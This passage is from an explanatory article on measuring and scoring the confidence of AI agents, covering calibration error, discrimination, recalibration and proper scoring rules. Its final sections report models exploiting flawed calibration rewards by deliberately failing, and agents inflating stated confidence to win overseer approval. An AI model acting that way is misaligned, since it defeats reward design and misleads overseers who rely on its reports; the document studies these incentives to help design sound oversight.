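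Suppose Agent A states 0.99999 for one of its 100 harmful actions and 0.90 for everything else, as before. Its ECE rises from 0 to about 0.002, which evaluators would call excellent, but its CSR rises from 1 to 101. If the actions were deletions of customer records with a harm cost of 10,000, the threshold would be 0.9999. Of its 1,000 proposed actions, the agent would then carry out only the harmful one it rated 0.99999.

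Real models should also be checked for calibration error at the top of the confidence scale. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports calibration error by confidence level. At the highest level, the error was 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Claude 4.5 Opus and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1. Trusting only answers at that level would therefore have worked well for GPT-5.2 and considerably less well for Gemini 3.1, whatever their overall ECE.

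The CSR doesn't correct the other faults. Agents A and C both have a CSR of exactly 1, so it doesn't distinguish them. Agent B's is 0.39, which suggests underconfidence, but only its 800 actions at 0.90 are underconfident. They contribute 0.08 to the CSR, where perfect calibration would give 0.80. Its 200 actions at 0.70 are overconfident and contribute 0.31, where perfect calibration would give 0.20, but the overall figure doesn't show this. Martin-Maroto and colleagues accept that the CSR can be safe even when the confidences carry no information. They recommend reporting it with a second number, the share of the agent's total confidence that falls on correct predictions. That share is 0.90 for A, 0.92 for B and 0.95 for C, so it distinguishes all three, but it ranks C above B even though B does less harm at $K = 5$.

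### Bins and small samples

The ECE also depends on where the bins begin and end. Suppose an agent proposes 100 refunds. It states a confidence of 0.82 for 50 of them, and all 50 go well. It states 0.88 for the other 50, of which 35 go well. With bins of width 0.1, all 100 refunds fall in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9, where the average confidence is 0.85 and the success rate is 85 percent, so the ECE is zero. With bins of width 0.05, the two groups fall in separate bins, each with a gap of 0.18 between confidence and success rate, so the ECE is 0.18.

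At $K = 5$ this agent makes the wrong decision about all 100 refunds. The threshold of 0.83 falls between its two confidences, so it declines the 50 refunds that would all go well and issues the other 50, 15 of which do harm. In the wider bin, the underconfidence at 0.82 cancels the overconfidence at 0.88. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) states that, in general, a low binned ECE protects a decision maker who responds to the binned forecast, which here is 0.85 for every refund. But agents respond to their own unrounded confidence.

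Narrower bins reduce this cancellation but contain fewer actions, so chance alone produces gaps. In a test of 100 actions, a perfectly calibrated agent whose confidences are spread evenly over ten bins will have a measured ECE of about 0.10 on average, roughly the same as B's real miscalibration. With 1,000 actions, it will still be about 0.03. An agent like A, which puts all 100 actions in one bin, will average about 0.02. In small tests, agents that always state the same confidence therefore tend to get a lower measured ECE than agents that distinguish between cases, even when both are perfectly calibrated.

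Rossellini and colleagues prove that when confidence can take any value, no method, however it chooses bins, can reliably estimate the true ECE from a finite sample without assumptions about the data. The exception is confidence that takes a limited number of values. This may be the case when an agent states round figures such as 0.90 and 0.95, but it usually isn't when an evaluator reads confidence from the agent's internal probabilities.

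Their alternative, *Cutoff Calibration Error*, does without fixed bins. It looks at every possible interval of confidence and reports the worst total gap it finds:

$$\max_{I} \left| \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i \,:\, c_i \in I} (Y_i - c_i) \right| .$$

For the 100 refunds, an interval that contains 0.82 but not 0.88 gives 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09, so the cancellation no longer hides the problem. The measure suits decisions to act or decline because a threshold divides the confidences into two intervals. An evaluator can also estimate it from a finite sample whatever the data look like, although the proven margin of error is very wide. For 1,000 actions, the margin is about 0.71 with 95 percent probability, and reducing it to 0.05 would take about 200,000 actions. The estimate may well be much better in practice. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) offers another measure, rankECE, and proves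 that it can be estimated and is useful for decisions. All of these measures still give Agent A a perfect score, because they measure only calibration.

### Calibration and discrimination in recent agents

The two properties have also diverged in tests of real agents. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They used the 165 validation tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks with no known faults. Each model attempted each task five times and rated its confidence after each attempt.

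Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and the Claude models were especially well calibrated on both benchmarks. Discrimination also generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it did not improve noticeably and got worse in some of the most recent models. So on GAIA, a user could trust the newer models' average confidence more, but could not pick out their failures any better.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained their models for calibration, though they can't confirm this from outside. Rising accuracy could also have lowered ECE. If an agent always states 0.95 confidence, its ECE is 0.35 when it succeeds on 60 percent of tasks and 0.05 when it succeeds on 90 percent, though its AUROC is 0.50 both times. Rising accuracy can't be the whole explanation, since on the proof benchmark accuracy and calibration tend to rise together but are far from perfectly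 correlated. Still, readers need to see AUROC alongside an improvement in ECE before they interpret it as better self-knowledge.

The faulty answer keys in τ-bench worsened measured calibration. When Rabanser and colleagues compared the 26 clean tasks with the full set, calibration was among the measures that improved most on the clean ones.

Errors in the answer key can change which agent looks best. Suppose a random tenth of the three agents' outcomes are recorded backwards.

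| Agent | ECE with correct outcomes | ECE with a tenth recorded wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.080 |
| B | 0.104 | 0.040 |
| C | 0 | 0.089 |

B now has the lowest calibration error. Its actions at 0.90 succeed 99 percent of the time but, because of the faulty records, are recorded as succeeding 89 percent of the time, which is by coincidence close to its stated confidence. C, whose confidences were exactly right, now has the highest error. An evaluator should therefore check a sample of the outcomes by hand, especially the recorded failures at high confidence, before treating a difference of a few hundredths in ECE as real.

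### What calibration guarantees

Despite these faults, calibration has a strong theoretical argument in its favour. If a forecast is calibrated, someone who wants the best average result has no better rule for turning the forecast into an action than to act as if the forecast were true. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) states this result and credits it to earlier work going back to Foster and Vohra in 1997.

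The proof for an agent that acts or declines starts by grouping the proposed actions by stated confidence. Because the agent is calibrated, a share $p$ of the actions with stated confidence $p$ go well. A rule based only on stated confidence can't distinguish between actions in the same group, so the best such rule acts on the whole group if that brings a gain on average and declines the whole group if it brings a loss. Applying the threshold $K/(K+1)$ to the stated confidence does this for every group.

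Rossellini and colleagues extend the guarantee to forecasts that are only roughly calibrated. They compare trusting the forecast with using the best possible rule based on the same forecast, and prove that the difference in average loss is at most the ECE. Their losses are scaled so that the two kinds of mistake add up to 1. In the units used here, where a harmful action costs $K$ and a missed good one costs 1, the bound becomes

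$$\text{extra loss per proposed action} \;\le\; (K+1) \times \text{ECE}.$$

This bound is the best reason to measure ECE, and it also shows how small the ECE must be. At $K = 5$, an ECE of 0.01 limits the extra loss to 0.06 per proposed action. At $K = 20$, the limit is 0.21, about a fifth of the value of a good action. For the agent that deleted customer records, with an ECE of 0.002 and a $K$ of 10,000, the limit is about 19 per proposed action, and the actual loss was 10. The bound applies only to the true ECE, computed at each exact confidence, so a binned ECE of zero doesn't rule out extra loss, as the 100 refunds showed.

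None of this helps Agent A, because the theorem compares ways of using one forecast, not one forecast with another. Given A's forecast, the best policy at $K = 5$ is to carry out every action, including the 100 harmful ones. C's confidence is also calibrated, but applying the theorem to C's two groups means declining 100 actions, 73 of which would do harm. A and C differ in how much their confidence reveals about each action, which forecasters call resolution.

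The theorem also assumes that only the average result matters. A company that could not survive one very large loss might want a guarantee about how much it could lose. Kiyani and colleagues show that a *prediction set*, a list of possible outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, suits such a risk-averse user better. The best policy is then to choose the action whose worst result within the set is least bad.

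### What recalibration adds

The theorem does help Agent B, because B's two groups are already informative and only the numbers attached to them are wrong. If the company restates 0.90 as 0.99 and 0.70 as 0.54, B's ECE falls to zero and its AUROC stays at 0.90.

Recalibrated B decides correctly in both groups at every value of $K$ in the earlier table. At $K = 2$ it now declines the 200 doubtful actions, which reduces harmful actions from 100 to 8. At $K = 20$, where the threshold is 0.95, raw B declines everything and is useless, while recalibrated B carries out the 800 actions at 0.99, 8 of which are harmful. At $K = 5$ recalibration changes nothing, since raw B was already on the right side of the threshold in both groups.

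The new numbers are estimates. Eight failures in 800 actions are compatible with a true success rate from about 0.980 to 0.995. That whole range is above 0.95, so the company can rely on the decision at $K = 20$. It could not rely on one at $K = 50$, where the threshold is 0.980, at the bottom of the range. With less data, recalibration can be dangerous. If the company tested only 80 of the actions at 0.90, it would have a 45 percent chance of seeing no failures. A method that copied the observed success rate would then restate 0.90 as 1, and the agent would act in that group however harmful a mistake would be.

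Martin-Maroto and colleagues found this problem in practice. They trained classifiers on 15 standard datasets, mostly tables of medical, financial and similar records. They then recalibrated the classifiers with *isotonic regression*, which fits a rising step function to the observed success rates, and with *Platt scaling*, which fits a smooth S-shaped curve. They counted a dataset as risky if its CSR was more than one standard deviation above 1.

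| Confidence | Risky datasets | More than three standard deviations above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Not recalibrated | 6 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Isotonic regression | 11 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Platt scaling | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

If every calibration case on the top step of an isotonic regression fit was a success, that step gets a value of exactly 1, and any later failure on it counts as an error made with certainty. Some perfectly calibrated classifiers would also deviate by more than one standard deviation, but chance can't explain ten datasets beyond three.

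This is compatible with the work of Rossellini and colleagues, which appears to reach the opposite verdict. They prove that isotonic regression brings Cutoff Calibration Error towards zero as the data grow, and give an example in which Platt scaling stays miscalibrated even with unlimited data. Cutoff Calibration Error weights each gap by the number of cases, so a few mistakes made with certainty barely affect it, while the CSR depends almost entirely on them. For an agent with a high harm cost, those mistakes matter more. A company that uses isotonic regression should therefore cap the recalibrated confidence at a level its data can support, such as 0.98 for B's top group.

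Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination deserves more attention. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls AUROC less interpretable than calibration and less useful for deployment. The company can't tell from B's AUROC of 0.90 at what confidence to stop, but it can from a calibrated probability. Rabanser and colleagues answer that an agent with good discrimination and poor calibration can still be useful, since a company can let it handle the half of the cases it is most confident about and send the rest to a person. Their point matters more for judging whether an agent declines when it should, because recalibration can repair B but not A.

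### Independence from general capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) make another argument for calibration error as a safety metric in *Safetywashing*. They worry that developers can present ordinary capability gains as safety progress, because many safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability. To find out which ones do, they correlated each benchmark's scores with general capability across dozens of models.

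The study compared two calibration measures with accuracy. Root-mean-square calibration error is similar to ECE but squares the gaps before averaging them. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome. The language models answered MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and the vision models classified photographs from ImageNet.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy, chat models | Correlation with accuracy, vision models |
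|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square calibration error | 0.201 | 0.152 |
| Brier score | 0.955 | 0.985 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that calibration error measures something other than capability, and that using the Brier score to compare different models is highly misleading because it acts as a proxy for accuracy. They also found that chat models were worse calibrated than the base models they are built from, so calibration can get worse as models become more useful. On this evidence, a developer could not reduce calibration error just by training a larger model, which is an advantage in a safety metric.

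Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation with capability does not show that a benchmark is good. A random score would also be uncorrelated with capability. Calibration error can be independent of accuracy partly because an agent of any ability can bring the error to zero by always stating its own success rate as its confidence, which is the same fault that makes Agent A possible.

Each of the three agents proposes the same 1,000 actions, of which 900 would go well, so no difference between them can come from accuracy. Root-mean-square calibration error is 0 for A, 0.108 for B and 0 for C. At $K = 5$, A takes 100 harmful actions, B takes 8 and C takes 27. Even with capability held fixed, calibration error ranks A, the most harmful agent, equal to C and better than B, the least harmful.

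Requiring a metric to be independent of capability may also be wrong for this purpose. An agent has to understand the fare rules and read the booking correctly to recognise that a refund would pay the customer twice, and a more capable model will often do this better. A good measure of whether the agent declines harmful refunds could therefore rise with capability and still measure safety. Ren and colleagues want to know whether safety research achieves more than capability research would have anyway, but a travel company deciding whether to give an agent access to its payment system needs to know how many harmful refunds the agent will issue, regardless of what reduced the number.

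## Scoring probabilities with proper scoring rules

Calibration error and AUROC measure separate properties, calibration and discrimination, so an evaluator who reports both has no way to weigh one against the other. A *proper scoring rule* compares each confidence with its own outcome before averaging, so calibration and discrimination both affect a single number.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

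The *Brier score* of one action is $(c - Y)^2$, the squared difference between confidence and outcome. An agent's Brier score is the average over all its actions, and lower is better. A refund at a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.01 if it goes well and 0.81 if it does harm. The *logarithmic score*, or log loss, is $-\ln c$ for an action that goes well and $-\ln(1-c)$ for one that does harm, which gives 0.11 and 2.30 for the same refund. The two scores differ most on confident errors, because the Brier score cannot exceed 1 and the logarithmic score has no maximum. A harmful refund at a confidence of 0.9999 has a Brier score of almost 1 and a logarithmic score of 9.2.

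A score is *proper* if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability, and *strictly proper* if every other report does worse. Suppose a refund will go well with probability $p$ and the agent states $c$. Its expected Brier score is

$$\begin{aligned} E\,[(c-Y)^2] &= p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 \\ &= (c-p)^2 + p(1-p). \end{aligned}$$

If an event has true probability $p$ and the agent reports $c$, the expected Brier score is $p(1-p) + (c-p)^2$. Only the second term depends on the report, and it is zero only when $c = p$, so the Brier score is strictly proper. For a refund with a true probability of 0.7, an honest report scores 0.21 on average, while a report of 0.9 scores a worse 0.25. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper.

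Some reasonable-looking scores are not proper. If the evaluator used the absolute difference $|c - Y|$, the expected score for the same refund would be $0.7(1-c) + 0.3c = 0.7 - 0.4c$. Lower scores are better, and this one falls as $c$ rises, so the agent would do best to report $c = 1$ even though the true probability is 0.7.

### Murphy's decomposition

A Brier score of 0.07 doesn't show whether an agent's confidences are badly calibrated or merely uninformative. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into parts that do. Suppose the agent uses a limited number of confidence values. Let group $j$ contain $n_j$ of the $n$ actions, with confidence $c_j$ and success rate $o_j$, and let $\bar{o}$ be the success rate over all actions. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, give the decomposition as

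$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}(o_j - c_j)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}(o_j - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}} .$$

*Reliability* is the average squared calibration gap, so lower is better despite the name. *Resolution* is how widely the groups' success rates spread around the overall rate. It is subtracted because an agent that separates good actions from harmful ones should get a lower score. *Uncertainty* is what an agent would score by always stating the overall success rate.

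For Agent B, which has 800 actions at 0.90 with a success rate of 0.99 and 200 at 0.70 with a success rate of 0.54, the parts are

$$\begin{aligned} \text{reliability} &= 0.8 \times 0.09^2 + 0.2 \times 0.16^2 = 0.0116 \\ \text{resolution} &= 0.8 \times 0.09^2 + 0.2 \times 0.36^2 = 0.0324 \\ \text{uncertainty} &= 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.0900 \end{aligned}$$

and its Brier score is 0.0116 − 0.0324 + 0.0900 = 0.0692. The same calculation for the other agents gives the following.

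| Agent | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.0900 | 0.325 |
| B | 0.0116 | 0.0324 | 0.0900 | 0.0692 | 0.251 |
| B, recalibrated | 0 | 0.0324 | 0.0900 | 0.0576 | 0.183 |
| C | 0 | 0.0441 | 0.0900 | 0.0459 | 0.180 |

Agent A, whose ECE was perfect, now ranks last. Its resolution is zero because it puts every action in one group. Recalibrating B removes its reliability penalty of 0.0116 but doesn't change its resolution, because the groups still contain the same actions.

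The uncertainty term explains why Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores closely track accuracy. The three agents propose the same 1,000 actions, so they share the same uncertainty term. An agent that succeeded at 97 percent of its proposals and stated 0.97 for all of them would score 0.0291, much better than C, even though it couldn't tell good actions from harmful ones. An evaluator should compare agents' Brier scores on the same proposed actions, or report reliability and resolution separately.

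### Refinement

Recalibrated B and C are both perfectly calibrated, and C has the higher resolution. Under DeGroot and Fienberg's stricter test, one agent's forecasts are more refined than another's if scrambling them could produce the other's. Anyone with the more refined forecasts could do this scrambling and so copy any decision based on the less refined ones. The more refined forecaster is therefore at least as good whatever weight is given to harm, and under every proper score.

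Both B and C are more refined than A, because merging either agent's groups produces A's single group. But neither B nor C is more refined than the other. Scrambling mixes groups, so the new success rates always lie between the old ones. C's best group succeeds 97 percent of the time, so scrambling C's groups can't produce B's 99 percent group. B's worst group succeeds 54 percent of the time, so scrambling B's groups can't produce C's 27 percent group. B is better at picking out actions that are almost certainly safe, and C is better at picking out actions that will probably do harm. Ranking one above the other with a single number requires an assumption about which ability matters more.

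### Decomposing the score without bins

Murphy's formula is exact when the agent uses a few round confidence values. If every action has a slightly different confidence, the evaluator has to group the actions into bins, and the terms of the formula then depend on the choice of bins, as ECE does. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted calibration for one set of rainfall forecasts with 9, 10 and 11 bins and got three drastically different plots.

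CORP determines the bins from the data instead of fixing them in advance. It sorts the actions by confidence and starts with each action in its own bin, with a success rate of 0 or 1. If a bin has a higher success rate than the next one up, CORP merges the two and uses their combined rate. It repeats this until the success rate never falls as confidence rises. Suppose an agent issues five refunds with confidence 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and they turn out harmful, good, harmful, good and good. The refund at 0.6 has a higher success rate than the one at 0.7, so their bins merge, and the estimated success rates become 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

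This is isotonic regression, which gave Martin-Maroto and colleagues' classifiers dangerous certainty when they used it for recalibration. Here it only measures the agent and doesn't change the confidence the agent acts on. *Miscalibration* is how much the score improves when the fitted rates replace the original confidences. *Discrimination* is how much better the fitted rates score than a constant forecast of the overall rate. These definitions work for any proper score. With the Brier score, they equal Murphy's reliability and resolution whenever the agent uses only a few confidence values and success rates never fall as confidence rises.

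Dimitriadis and colleagues applied the method to daily rainfall forecasts for Niamey, in Niger, over 86 days in 2016.

| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European weather centre's raw ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| Historical rainfall frequencies | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.244 |
| Ensemble after statistical correction | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 |
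| Statistical model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 |

The raw ensemble, from one of the world's leading forecasting systems, scored 0.266, worse than the 0.244 a constant forecast would have scored. Yet its discrimination was second best, and without its miscalibration it would have scored 0.200 and moved from last place to first. It resembles Agent B, whose forecasts are useful but whose stated probabilities are wrong. The discrimination figures are somewhat overstated because CORP fits its rates to the same 86 days on which it scores them.

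CORP assumes that success rates rise with confidence and treats any fall as noise. The 100 refunds from the discussion of bins violate this assumption, because all 50 at a confidence of 0.82 went well but only 35 of the 50 at 0.88 did. Murphy's formula gives a reliability of 0.0324 and a resolution of 0.0225. CORP merges the two groups and reports a miscalibration of 0.0099 and a discrimination of zero. For an agent that acts above a confidence threshold, that zero is more useful than Murphy's resolution, since no threshold would pick out the better refunds. But an evaluator who reads only CORP's output won't learn that the order is reversed, a fault the company could fix.

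### Different risks at the same confidence

Recalibrated B assigns a 0.54 probability of success to each of 200 refunds, and 108 of them go well. Suppose 100 are for domestic fares, of which 98 go well, and 100 are for international fares, of which 10 go well. B is perfectly calibrated because the overall success rate is exactly 0.54, but its confidence is much too low for the domestic refunds and much too high for the international ones.

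Kull and Flach named this kind of error *grouping loss* in 2015. Let $Q$ be the true probability that an action goes well given everything about the case, and let $C$ be the average of $Q$ over all actions with the same stated confidence $S$. The Brier score then splits into

$$\underbrace{E(S-C)^2}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{E(C-Q)^2}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{E\,[Q(1-Q)]}_{\text{irreducible loss}} .$$

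For recalibrated B the calibration loss is zero. The 200 refunds are a fifth of the total, and B's forecast for each is 0.44 away from the true probability, so the grouping loss is 0.2 × 0.44² = 0.0387, assuming that the other 800 all carry the same risk. That is two thirds of B's Brier score of 0.0576. Murphy's decomposition doesn't show the grouping loss separately, because uncertainty minus resolution gives only the sum of grouping loss and irreducible loss. An evaluator who saw a Brier score of 0.0576 and perfect reliability might conclude that the remaining loss was unavoidable, although B could have avoided most of it by looking at the type of fare.

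The damage depends on the threshold. At $K = 1$, B issues all 200 refunds for a total gain of 16, when issuing only the domestic ones would have gained 96. At $K = 5$, it declines all 200, including 98 good domestic refunds.

Nobody can measure grouping loss directly, since $Q$ is unknown. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, showed how to estimate a lower bound on it. They take cases with similar confidence, use half of them to find features that separate successes from failures, and compare success rates between the resulting subgroups in the other half. Differences larger than chance and binning would produce must come from grouping loss, although the subgroups may miss some of it.

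Fifteen image classifiers trained on ordinary photographs showed little or no grouping loss on new photographs of the same kind. On paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same objects, most of them had substantial grouping loss, which recalibration didn't remove. One recalibrated network was calibrated on average but strongly overconfident on some kinds of image and underconfident on others. A language model that sorted questions by topic showed the same pattern, with grouping loss on topics absent from its training and no evidence of any on familiar ones.

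Although these are classifiers rather than agents, the company could run the same check on its sandbox results by comparing success rates at each confidence level across fare types, countries and customer groups. It should repeat the check when the agent takes on a new market, because large overestimates and underestimates of success may cancel out and leave the overall calibration curve still looking good.

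### Proper scores as averages over thresholds

C has a clearly better Brier score than recalibrated B, 0.0459 to 0.0576. But if each agent applies the threshold for $K = 5$, C carries out 27 harmful actions and B only 8, and B's total gain is higher, 752 to 738. The rankings differ because of the harm costs that the Brier score assumes.

Let the threshold be $t = K/(K+1)$, where carrying out a harmful action is $K$ times as bad as declining a good one. The agent loses $t$ for each harmful action it carries out and $1-t$ for each good action it declines, so the two losses are in the ratio $K$ to 1. $L(t)$ is the average loss of an agent that acts whenever its confidence $c$ that an action is good is at least $t$.

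Now add up the loss from one action over all thresholds between 0 and 1. If the action is harmful, the agent pays $t$ at every threshold up to $c$. If it is good, the agent pays $1-t$ at every threshold above $c$. Giving every threshold a weight of 2 produces

$$\int_0^c 2t\,dt = c^2 \quad\text{(harmful)}, \qquad \int_c^1 2(1-t)\,dt = (1-c)^2 \quad\text{(good)},$$

which is the Brier score. With the weight $1/(t(1-t))$ instead,

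$$\int_0^c \frac{dt}{1-t} = -\ln(1-c) \quad\text{(harmful)}, \qquad \int_c^1 \frac{dt}{t} = -\ln c \quad\text{(good)},$$

which is the logarithmic score. Schervish (1989), in *A general method for comparing probability assessors*, showed that proper scores in general have this form. Each is a weighted average of decision losses, and they differ only in the weights. Accuracy belongs to the same family, with all its weight on $t = 0.5$, where a harmful action costs no more than a missed good one. The Behavioral Alignment Score, a recent measure for models that may abstain, also averages over thresholds.

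The average losses of the calibrated agents show where B and C differ.

| Harm cost $K$ | Threshold $t$ | Loss of A | Loss of recalibrated B | Loss of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.027 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.067 | 0.041 | 0.027 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.083 | 0.025 | 0.027 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.043 | 0.013 | 0.027 |

C does better at thresholds between 0.27 and 0.81, and B does better between 0.81 and 0.99, which corresponds to harm costs from about 4.3 to 99. The Brier score weights all values of $t$ equally, so half of its weight falls on harm costs below 1 and less than a fifth on harm costs above 4.3. C's advantage at low thresholds contributes 0.0146 to the difference between their Brier scores, and B's advantage at high thresholds offsets only 0.0029 of that.

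The logarithmic score gives more weight to extreme costs. It spreads its weight evenly over the logarithm of the harm cost $K$, so harm costs from 10 to 20 count as much as those from 1 to 2. This almost closes the gap. C still scores slightly better, at 0.180 against 0.183, but only because the score also counts harm costs below 1. Few companies would expect a harmful payment to cost less than a good one gains.

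### Restricting the range of thresholds

Assel and colleagues (2017) made the same complaint in medical statistics, arguing that the Brier score is unsuitable for judging diagnostic tests because it includes trade-offs that no clinician would consider. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, accept the complaint but still average the loss, using only thresholds from $a$ to $b$ that experts consider plausible.

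The calculation is short. Move every confidence below $a$ up to $a$ and every confidence above $b$ down to $b$, which statisticians call *clipping*. Then

$$\text{average loss} = \frac{1}{2(b-a)} \Bigl[\, \overline{(Y - \text{clip}(c))^2} \;-\; \overline{(Y - \text{clip}(Y))^2} \,\Bigr],$$

where the bars are averages over all actions. (Flores and colleagues' main statement of the formula omits the 2 that appears in their proof. This doesn't affect rankings.) For harm costs from 5 to 20, the thresholds run from 0.83 to 0.95, and the average losses are 0.078 for A, 0.041 for B, 0.019 for recalibrated B and 0.027 for C. Recalibrated B now leads.

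Flores and colleagues found a similar reversal with real data on breast cancer. Doctors offer the preventive drug tamoxifen to women whose risk exceeds a threshold, but published thresholds range from 1.66 to 3 percent. Of the four models they compared, one trained to focus on risks near 2 percent had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. But over the published range of thresholds, it had the lowest average loss, 0.000545 against 0.000662.

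A good objection to this proposal is that the choice of range can decide the result. For harm costs from 2 to 10, the average loss is 0.029 for recalibrated B and 0.027 for C, so C again has the lower loss. An evaluator should therefore fix the range before seeing the scores and also plot the loss at each threshold, as Flores and colleagues recommend.

The comparison also depends on the units of loss. A missed good refund adds 0.17 to the loss at $K = 5$ but only 0.05 at $K = 20$, although the company forgoes the same gain in both cases. If the evaluator instead fixes the gain from a good action at 1 and averages evenly over harm costs from 2 to 10, B beats C by 33 per 1,000 proposed actions. In those units, the Brier score's constant weight becomes $2(1-t)$, which shrinks towards zero as harm becomes more costly. Flores and colleagues prefer their units for medicine, where patients may agree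 on the value of survival but disagree about the burden of treatment. They list this as an assumption, and it fits the travel company less well because the gain from a good refund stays much the same while the harm varies.

Clipping also prevents the score from distinguishing between stated probabilities beyond the same end of the range. Flores and colleagues prove that the clipped score is proper but not strictly proper. If the range ends at 0.95, an agent with a true probability of 0.96 can state 0.96 or 0.99999 and get the same score. If the company later lets the agent delete customer records, where a mistake would do far more harm, its old scores can't show whether it stated those confidences honestly.

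All these averages also assume that the agent acts exactly when its confidence reaches the threshold, so they measure how good its decisions would be if it followed its confidence.

### Rewards that make honesty unprofitable

A proper scoring rule guarantees that an honest report is best only when the report affects nothing but the score. It doesn't guarantee that the agent will try to succeed. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that receive a reward for each answer and its stated confidence. If the reward is just the negative Brier score, a model that tries to answer, has a 60 percent chance of being right and reports that confidence gets −0.24 on average. It can get a perfect 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence.

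Adding a reward of 1 for each correct answer fixes this, because an honest attempt then has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36. In general, the expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which is never below zero. The same bonus doesn't fix the logarithmic score, under which deliberate failure still scores better than an honest attempt when the chance of success is low enough. Tan and colleagues report that models trained on ordinary question sets exploited rewards with this flaw on some questions.

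A harder problem arises when confidence decides whether the agent may act. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, model an agent that knows the true probability $p$ that its action will succeed. An overseer doesn't know $p$, and approves the action only if the stated confidence $c$ reaches a threshold $\tau$ announced in advance. The agent cares about its calibration score, with weight $w_C$, and about being allowed to act, with weight $w_A$. If an approved action brings a task reward $R$, the agent's payoff is

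$$-\,w_C\,(c-p)^2 \;+\; w_A R \quad\text{if } c \ge \tau, \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\,w_C\,(c-p)^2 \quad\text{otherwise.}$$

When $p$ is below $\tau$, an honest report has a payoff of zero. Stating exactly $\tau$ costs $w_C(\tau - p)^2$ and earns $w_A R$, so exaggeration pays whenever

$$w_A R > w_C (\tau - p)^2 .$$

Suppose the threshold is 0.83 and approval is worth a tenth as much as the calibration weight, so that $w_A R / w_C = 0.1$. The agent then gains by exaggerating whenever its true probability is between about 0.52 and 0.83. Recalibrated B assigns 0.54 to its 200 doubtful refunds, so it would state 0.83 for all of them and issue 92 more harmful refunds.

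A gentler approval rule still gives the agent a reason to exaggerate its confidence. Under a smooth proper score, a small exaggeration barely lowers the expected score, because the expected score is flat around the true probability, where it peaks. If the chance of approval rises at all with stated confidence, the agent gains more from a small exaggeration than it loses in score. Lovén and colleagues prove that adding any non-constant smooth function of the report to a strictly proper score makes it no longer strictly proper.

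The trilemma in the title concerns three goals: always choosing the most rewarding action, always stating its true probability of success, and always getting approval. Lovén and colleagues prove that no agent can achieve all three if, for some tasks, the most rewarding action has a probability of success below the threshold. This result follows almost directly from the definitions, since an honest report of that probability doesn't get approval. The company wants an agent that gives up the third goal and declines when it should. The inequality is more worrying because it shows when an agent would rather give up honesty.

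The theorem requires the stated confidence to be right for each individual action. Lovén and colleagues point out that the theorem fails under the weaker definition of calibration that ECE measures. An agent under pressure to act could copy Agent A, which would get all 1,000 actions approved at a threshold of 0.83, and a calibration audit would find nothing wrong.

### What the overseer can do

An overseer who knows how much the agent values approval can raise the threshold to compensate. If the company wants to allow actions with a true probability of at least $p_{\min}$, it can set

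$$\tau = p_{\min} + \sqrt{w_A R / w_C} .$$

Agents with probabilities from $p_{\min}$ up to $\tau$ will then exaggerate and get approval, while those below $p_{\min}$ would lose more by exaggerating than they would gain from approval. The decisions are therefore right even though the exaggerated reports are false. This works only if $\tau$ is no higher than 1. With $p_{\min} = K/(K+1)$, $w_A R / w_C$ can be at most $1/(K+1)^2$, which is 0.028 at $K = 5$ and 0.0023 at $K = 20$. So the more harm a mistake does, the smaller the ratio at which the remedy fails. The remedy also requires every doubtful action to bring the same reward.

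The formula depends on the Brier score, under which exaggerating by a given amount carries the same expected penalty at every probability. Lovén and colleagues see this as a reason to weight all thresholds equally, as the Brier score does. It is also a reason not to restrict the thresholds when the score is used as a training reward. A score clipped to the range from 0.83 to 0.95 gives an agent with a true probability of 0.5 the same result whether it states 0.5 or 0.83. If the approval threshold is also 0.83, the agent can exaggerate enough to reach it without any penalty.

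Another remedy is to have one model choose the action and a second model, whose reward doesn't depend on approval, state the confidence. This removes the incentive to exaggerate, but the second model needs as much information about the action as the first. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewing agents were still badly overconfident, even though they had no stated reward for approving anything.

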